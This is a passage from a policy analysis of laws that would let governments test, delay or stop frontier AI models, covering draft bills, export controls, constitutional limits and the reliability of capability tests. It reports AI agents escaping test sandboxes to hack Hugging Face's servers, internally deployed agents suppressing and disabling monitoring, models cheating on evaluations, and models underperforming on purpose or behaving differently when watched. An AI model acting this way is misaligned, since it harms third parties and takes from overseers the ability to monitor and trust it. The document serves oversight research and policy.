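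The exclusion for testing is a more serious obstacle. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the draft requires it to take place in a controlled environment. The department could argue that the controlled environment ended at the edge of the sandbox, so an attack on another company's live servers was no longer part of the test. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on ExploitGym tasks, and that these were "other structured testing", which the draft does not define.

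The events of May might have fallen within the bill more easily, because the agents first reached the internet during training rather than testing. If this was a covered incident, a report would have been due by about mid-June, about four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The most likely category is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. OpenAI could object that the agents had the intended goal, a high score on their tasks, and went wrong only in how they pursued it. It could also argue that the company was not "aware" of something just because one team had noticed it.

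The early report would have been more useful than the shutdown power. OpenAI could already stop its own evaluations, and began to do so on the day of the alarm, but it had not recognised the problem sooner. Congress could make the bill cover such cases by ending the testing exclusion once a model acts on a system outside the test, and by including unauthorised methods as well as unintended goals.

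The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January.

### Duties on internal use in California and Europe

California already regulates some internal use through SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a framework that covers the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from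 internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

The law lets companies design these practices and lets government bodies check the companies' claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) calls this approach a way to generate evidence for later policy. The law does not give officials a right to use the model, so the state learns about internal use mainly from what the developer reports.

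SB 53 has a narrower exclusion for tests than the Kill Switch Act. A developer must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, so the exclusion probably wouldn't have applied. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law's other reportable incidents all involve actual harm, such as an injury. A developer might therefore not have to report agents that broke into a company's servers without hurting anyone.

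California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He counts 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

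Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also points to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is better evidence for regulating everyday internal use than the Hugging Face breach, which came from an evaluation. If Bonta wins, however, the court will set rules for internal testing only after the damage has been done, and only for one company.

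The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies earlier in development. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at chosen points, such as when training has used a given amount of compute. Their reports to the AI Office must also describe how a model has helped to develop other models.

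But a signatory must file its report on a model around the time it puts the model on the European market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before then. A developer that never released a model might never have to file one. European officials would therefore have had a stronger claim to information about GPT-5.6 Sol than about Internal Model 1.

### Evaluators inside the companies

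In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go beyond these duties by hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, these evaluators could watch training and question staff, whereas an ordinary outside tester might only examine a model shortly before release.

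Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work. Its six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can get checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on their needs. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. The Hugging Face agents first learned to communicate during this kind of training. Apollo Research will check whether models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

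Both programmes are voluntary, and the companies choose the evaluators. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of partners but thought they got less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

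Control over what evaluators publish is also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information and does not seek approval over the full text.

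Infobae reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful in its report on the pace of Anthropic's research, a project that began before the embedded programme. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

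This is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from the government. A statute could require companies to host independent evaluators and send their unredacted reports to CAISI. Officials would then learn about training without placing their own staff in every company, and a developer could not end the arrangement over findings it disliked.

### The costs of starting early

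Earlier access exposes more of a developer's secrets. A tester who arrives just before release mainly needs the model, while one who arrives during training also needs the developer's plans, data and methods, which rivals would most like to have. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Barring evaluators in this way could leave governments short of testers, because few people have the skills. Access to checkpoints also means more copies of the model weights to protect.

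Results from unfinished models are easy to misread. A checkpoint can fail a test of hacking skill and pass it after another month of training, or look dangerous because it has not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. Tests of finished models have limits too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much about behaviour outside the specific test setting. Early tests are therefore more useful for deciding how tightly to contain and monitor a model than for deciding whether to release it.

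The tests themselves are also dangerous. The Hugging Face agents were taking a dangerous-capability test with reduced safeguards, which is what government testers would ask for. If officials tested models earlier and more often, they would need sandboxes that capable agents could not escape, or they might cause the kind of incident they were trying to prevent.

A law would also have to define when a model exists. OpenAI was training several research models in May and June, and more than one training run may contribute to a single model. If every checkpoint counted, developers would send the government many notices about models they were about to discard. But a developer could avoid the duty by continuing to train if only finished models counted. A compute threshold like the EU AI Act's sets a clear date for notice but is little help in deciding when a test would be worthwhile.

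The permissions a developer gives a model are a better guide to when access should begin. Access could begin when a model above the compute threshold can first run code on a computer connected to the developer's wider network. Internal Model 1 would have qualified in May, because its sandboxes could reach the shared package server. So would many other research models, far more than a government office could test. The law could give officials the right to inspect all of them and let the office choose which to test.

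Developers should not have to wait for these inspections. A hold at this stage would stop research whenever the office fell behind, and it would apply to many models that nobody meant to release. If an inspection found something alarming, officials would need a separate power, such as the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, to restrict internal use.

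## What law could compel testing or delay in the United States?

Without a statute on frontier models, presidents have had to rely on older laws on defence production, exports and sanctions. They can use the defence production laws to make companies hand over information, and the export and sanctions laws to stop companies from supplying foreigners. None of these laws clearly lets the government withhold a model from Americans. A general power to delay releases would therefore need a new statute, which developers could challenge on constitutional grounds.

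### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) explains that President Biden's 2023 executive order appears to have relied on this power. The order required companies building or planning to build the most powerful models to report on their training runs and how they secured them, who held the model weights, and the results of red-teaming. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Just Security notes. A later president could revive it without a new AI law, but only while the Act is in force. Congress renews the Act for a few years at a time, and the 2019 renewal ran to September 2025.

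Lawyers disagree about how far section 705 goes. The Commerce Department has mostly used it for one-off surveys of defence industries, whereas Biden's order demanded reports "on an ongoing basis". Critics said the Act exists to promote production, not to restrict it. Bullock and colleagues find this argument legally dubious, because safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the Act is meant to increase supplies and that relying on it carries too high a risk of losing in court. Nobody sued before Trump revoked the order, so no judge has ruled on the question. Section 705 is worded broadly enough that a reporting duty would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge.

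A compulsory government test would be harder to defend. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act also lets officials inspect a company's "premises or property", and a model is arguably property. But the inspection has to help carry out the Act. A company that wilfully refuses can be fined no more than $10,000, although an individual could also go to prison for up to a year. The section also doesn't let officials delay a release because of what they find.

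Title I of the Act also lets the president put defence orders ahead of private ones and allocate scarce materials. An agency could try to use a priority order to get early use of a model. But current regulations let a company turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, and a developer could say it doesn't supply models without safeguards. Bullock and colleagues also consider a plan to allocate AI chips only to developers that meet licensing requirements. They think it unlikely, because no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The plan would also come too late for a model the developer had already trained.

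### Export controls

Export controls can delay a model's release or cut off some of its users. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Most controls apply to items on a public list, but Commerce can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company has good reason to comply with a requirement before challenging it.

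The June letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was much broader. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". The letter also covered "deemed exports", meaning releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as exports to that person's home country.

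On this theory, a Canadian engineer who asked Fable 5 a question from an office in San Francisco was receiving an export to Canada. Anthropic had not asked customers for their nationality, and customers could fake their location with commercial software, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data, Anthropic might be able to obey a second letter by cutting off only foreigners.

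Commerce has no stated power to order a test, but it can withhold an export licence until the company agrees to one. When Lutnick let selected users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June, he noted in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

A developer with only American customers and staff would not need an export license. The export rules also generally exempt software that anyone can obtain, so the Commerce Department might be unable to stop a developer from publishing its model's weights. Export controls are therefore weakest against publishing weights, the only kind of release that can't be reversed.

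### Was using Fable 5 an export?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things that Commerce might control: the model's weights, its answers, and use of the running model. The weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. An answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks.

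Export control law is hardest to apply to use of the model. Export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use software that runs on American servers. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests House members thought existing law didn't cover it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the directive an unprecedented use of export control laws.

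Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful, because customers receive only the model's answers, never its weights or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release of it. The department might reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model by distillation, or training another model on its answers. But the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

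Commerce also chose an odd rule. Its letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but covered foreigners from all countries. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, including Obernolte and Lieu, asked what evidence there was of such a use. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process the statute requires for controlling an emerging technology.

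The government can reasonably defend the letter's breadth. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* suggests that if a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. A ban limited to a few countries would also be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer could sign up with a false location. These reasons might justify a temporary worldwide rule, but they don't make using a model a release of technology, and the critics have the better reading of the regulations on that point. The government would do better to argue that dangerous answers are exports, but the letter named the two models and did not identify any answers that Commerce wanted to control.

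### The lawsuits

Legion LegalTech, a California company with some of its software developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside and planned to seek a temporary order blocking its enforcement, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the directive set a precedent the government could use against other companies, such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

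Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the controls. No judge ruled on whether the directive was lawful. The controls lasted 18 days, and the government could impose another short restriction that ended before a court ruled. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce from the usual rules on judicial review of agency decisions, so a challenger generally has to show that the department went beyond its powers altogether or violated the Constitution.

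A developer might instead challenge the government's motive, as Anthropic did in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In August a judge in Northern California found the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case, and Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Neither case concerned the release of a model, but they show that judges will hear such a claim and can disagree about it even when the government's hostility is public.

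### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so it suits restrictions on remote use of a model better than export controls do. A president could use it to stop a developer from serving a particular country or company, but it would be a poor basis for compelling tests of a model that an American company planned to sell to Americans.

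Unlike the export-control statute, IEEPA also has an exemption, the Berman Amendment, that stops the president from using it to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. Two federal judges relied on this exemption in 2020 to block parts of Trump's attempted ban on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials too. Partly for this reason, Harvard Law Review considers IEEPA an even weaker basis for the June directive than export controls. The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA further in February 2026, when it ruled that a president cannot use it to impose tariffs.

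### Which powers need Congress

Courts are wary of agencies that find large new powers in old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from using a general clause of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. It applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that the major questions doctrine would apply to a system of government approval for AI models.

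The doctrine applies less clearly to a letter like the one Anthropic received. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025 that it does not ordinarily apply to national security or foreign policy, where Congress tends to give presidents more discretion. Commerce could make the same argument for a control on foreign users. It would have much more trouble defending a rule that barred Americans from using any frontier model without official approval.

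| Power | Closest existing authority | Is a new statute needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | CAISI's agreements | No |
| Duty to notify | Defense Production Act, section 705 | Disputed; an ongoing duty is riskier than a single survey |
| Compelled access | Section 705's inspection power; pressure through export licences | Probably |
| Compelled access with a hold period | Export controls, for foreign users | Yes, for a hold that covers Americans |
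| Release authority: refusal before release | Export controls, for foreign users | Yes, for a refusal that covers Americans |
| Release authority: order to stop after release | Export controls or IEEPA, for foreign users | Yes, for an order that covers Americans |

Lawyers mostly agree that the strongest powers call for new legislation. Bullock and colleagues take a generous view of existing law, but even they say it could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a process if the federal government is going to switch models on and off. Lawyers disagree mainly about reporting duties and foreign users' access to running models.

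A new statute would also have to state plainly what powers it grants. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, for example, doesn't define its duty to "participate" in testing, so an energy secretary who used that duty to hold a model indefinitely would invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine. Congress would also have to let the agency write its regulations quickly. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of the draft that can take 90 days, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and another review of up to 90 days. Together these steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rules or answer the comments. In 2026, OpenAI made five record-setting releases within 210 days. Congress can waive the reviews and the comment period, and rules on military or foreign affairs are already exempt from public comment.

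### Code, weights and answers as speech

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop speech in advance. Courts presume that such a restriction, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. Delaying a model's release would raise this problem only if the release counted as speech or if the delay restricted someone else's speech.

The closest precedent is a 1990s dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The government treated encryption software as a military item and told him he needed an export licence. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him 2–1. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas to each other. It found the licensing rules unconstitutional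 because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided too little court supervision. By 1999 those rules were part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in 2026.

*Bernstein* is not binding on later courts. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion that year in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code but adding that judges should take account of what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law behind the order targeted the program's function, not its message.

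An AI model is further from ordinary speech than Snuffle was. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, since engineers write and discuss them. They don't think it protects the weights, which instruct a machine and nobody reads as an argument. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect. But the *Bernstein* majority expressed no opinion on object code, so the case does little to support their comparison. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study the model would have a better claim to be communicating than a company that sells access to a chatbot.

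A model's answers are more likely to receive First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher think courts would treat writing with a model much like writing with any other tool, even though the user has less control over the result. Listeners have rights too, and the legal scholar Eugene Volokh points out that the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. Another scholar, Peter Salib, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software or AI outputs are speech, and Mark and Scher sensibly advise legislators to assume a high level of protection.

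### What a hold would have to look like

If courts did treat a release as speech, they would next ask whether the law restricts the model because of its content. Testing whether a model will explain how to grow a pathogen looks more like a judgement about content than testing whether an agent can escape from a sandbox, which concerns conduct. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny to the pathogen test, which would require the government to show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it.

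Mark and Scher think it could do so for biological weapons. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups. The Court did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The argument is weaker for a danger nobody has yet observed, such as a future model escaping human control.

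The government would face a stricter test if it tried to stop someone from publishing AI research. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as allowing the government to block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979, a federal judge found that an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb met this standard, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. An order delaying the release of a commercial model would more likely count as a licensing scheme, which courts allow if it has enough safeguards.

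Many of those safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Mark and Scher list four: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Licensing rules that are neutral about content don't need all of them. The proposals in Congress would fare very differently under this list:

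- The American AI Security Act has a firm deadline, but it might still be too long. In 1968 the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film-licensing system that could take 50 to 57 days before a case reached court, and the NSA could take 60. The NSA could reply that censors can watch a film in two hours, whereas a model takes weeks to test. It would be harder to defend making a release wait, with no time limit, until the developer carried out the NSA's recommendations.
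- Anthropic's October draft would be the easiest to defend, because Commerce would have to convince a judge that the danger was imminent.
- The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would take effect without a judge. The bill's exception for constitutional claims matters here, since it could let a developer bring a First Amendment challenge during the first weeks.
- Jayapal's charter framework would be the most exposed, since it would make developers prove that their systems were safe before they could release them.

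If courts decided that weights and access to them were not speech, Congress would not need these safeguards to satisfy the First Amendment. The safeguards would still make an arbitrary decision easier to challenge.

### Searches and trade secrets

A law that only compelled testing would avoid most of the prior-restraint problem but raise other problems. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner refused. They could get one without evidence of wrongdoing by showing that they had chosen the site under a neutral plan. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because an owner who refused could be arrested before a neutral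 decision-maker had reviewed the demand.

Congress could meet this requirement fairly easily for a scheduled test. Officials could send the developer a written order specifying what they wanted, and the developer could ask a judge to review it before any fines began. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is more vulnerable to a legal challenge, since it would fine developers that refused a request for material and give them no special route to court.

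Surprise inspections of training or internal use would generally need a warrant. The Supreme Court has recognised only four industries as so closely regulated that inspectors need no warrant: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Congress could try to add frontier AI, but the Court warned in *Patel* against expanding the list.

Testers would also learn trade secrets, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to get its pesticides approved, and it objected when the law let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. For data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law had promised confidentiality, disclosure could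 amount to a taking. Disclosing data submitted later was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the terms by then and applied anyway. Even for the earlier data, Monsanto could only sue for compensation afterward and could not block the disclosure.

An AI statute could therefore limit the government's costs by stating in advance what testers may keep, share and publish. A developer that submitted a model on those terms would find it hard to claim later that it had expected secrecy. But the Court weakened this argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it said that selling ordinary produce, in that case raisins, is not a special benefit that the government can grant on the condition that people give up their property. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* partly because pesticides are dangerous, so developers and the government would dispute whether AI models are more like ordinary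 produce or pesticides.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, also struck down a public-health disclosure law on these grounds. The Massachusetts law would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A statute that kept technical details confidential and made public only a summary of the test results would be much less likely to be struck down.

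A developer would have a weaker claim for losses caused by a delay. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer would struggle to win compensation for a 60-day hold, even though a frontier model holds its value less well than land because a rival may overtake it within months.

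## Can governments test well enough to justify the power?

Even if a law survived in court, it would work only as well as the tests behind it. Testers would have to find dangers, and officials would then have to decide whether the findings justified delaying a release. A government can be good at finding dangers and still be bad at deciding which models to delay.

A tester who gets past a model's filter has shown that the filter has a flaw, and the developer can repeat the attack, fix the filter and ask the tester to try again. To refuse a release, officials also need to know how much the flaw would help a real attacker and whether models already on sale have the same flaw. If the testers find nothing, the model may be safe, or they may have stopped looking too soon.

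The June dispute over Fable 5 was mostly about how much a flaw mattered. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amazon's warning about a jailbreak led to the export controls, but cybersecurity experts later told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem. If the experts were right, the weakness was real but gave the government little reason to single out one company.

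### CAISI's money, leadership and influence

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund brings the total to about $15 million. UK AISI has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to government supercomputers. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In October the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

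CAISI is small, but Transformer reports that people in the field rate its technical staff among the best in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But the office has trouble competing for such people. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that expert testers could easily earn more in the private sector. The AI Security and Innovation Act would double CAISI's appropriation to $20 million, but the bill's sponsor, Obernolte, thinks the office needs about $100 million.

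CAISI has also lost two directors in a year. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*); other accounts blame the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. NIST's director then took over as acting head.

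In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Trump's executive order. Testing continued internally, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. By November CAISI still wasn't publishing, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings. Others think the arrangement could bring CAISI more attention and money.

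Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the tests are any good. The Trump administration agreed in September to settle a freedom-of-information lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, then refused to release key documents on its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy is reasonable, but officials could let outside scientists with security clearances check the methods without publishing the test questions.

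CAISI had little say in the decision to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown and that Fall received a briefing on its technical capabilities, but that the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among people with access to the president. CAISI had more influence once the models were offline. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. This is one official's account, but it suggests that the government had people who could assess the fixes.

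CAISI is weak, but another part of the government might be able to test models well. The American AI Security Act would assign the testing to the NSA, which is far larger than CAISI and has long experience of finding flaws in software. The bill would also require the NSA to run tests in biology, where its expertise is less obvious.

### How Britain tested Mythos Preview

UK AISI's published work gives a better idea of what a well-funded tester can do. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI first gave the model "capture-the-flag" tasks, which required it to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

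These tasks each test a narrow skill, whereas a real attack can involve dozens of steps across several computers. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each attempt. It took over the whole network in three of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

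Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the machinery. A few weeks later Anthropic gave the institute a newer version of the model. That version completed The Last Ones in six out of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in three out of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three out of 10 attempts.

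These results are strong evidence that Mythos Preview could attack a small, poorly defended network without human help. They don't show what it could do to a bank, because the simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore says it cannot be sure whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

Sceptics cited by Epoch AI, a research organisation, point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as a forecast of harm, but a few weeks without a catastrophe cannot show that a model is safe. GPT-5.5's safeguards may have stopped attackers, or the attackers may have needed more time.

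### Why a score makes a poor legal threshold

Suppose a law let the government refuse any model that completed The Last Ones in at least half its attempts. The government could refuse the second version of Mythos Preview, but not the first version or GPT-5.5. But 10 attempts are too few to show that their true success rates differ. With three successes out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. With six, it runs from about 26% to 88%. A developer could reasonably challenge a refusal in court on the grounds that chance could explain the difference.

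More attempts would narrow those ranges, but the result would still depend on the tester's budget. Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expects it to do better with more. In July UK AISI reported the same problem in tests of software engineering, mathematics and other subjects. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes its warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If a law set a pass mark without a budget, a testing office with little money would approve models that a better-funded one would refuse. If the law also set the budget, a criminal group or foreign government could still spend more than the testers had.

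Tests also quickly become too easy. UK AISI estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Only six of the tasks it uses for this would take an expert eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institute could tell that the model's time horizon was beyond what the test could measure, but not by how much. Governments could not enforce a threshold above that level until somebody wrote harder tasks.

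Cheating can change a result even more. In June 2026, METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. If the law set a limit of 24 hours, whether the model exceeded it would depend on how cheating was counted.

Both ways of scoring cheating are defensible. A model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can solve the problem, but it has shown that it can get around restrictions, which might worry a regulator more. The law could specify which way to score cheating, so that testers would at least treat developers alike. They would have to apply the rule often, since UK AISI reported in July finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

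A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. It could do badly on purpose to appear less capable, or follow the rules only because it is being checked. Either would make a dangerous model look safer. Testers need deep access to detect this, because they have to read the model's reasoning for signs of it, or train the model further and see whether its score rises more than the extra training would explain.

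### An invented example with 40 releases

Even a good test makes mistakes, and how much they matter depends on what officials do with the result. In a hypothetical example, developers submit 40 models in a year, and two are dangerous. The test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

On average, the test flags 1.4 dangerous models (70% of two) and 3.8 safe ones (10% of 38), or 5.2 in all. A flagged model therefore has only a 27% chance of being dangerous, even though the test is right about 90% of safe models. Most of the flagged models are safe because there are so many more safe models to test. The test also misses an average of 0.6 dangerous models. If its errors on the two dangerous models are independent, there is a 51% chance that it misses at least one.

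The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

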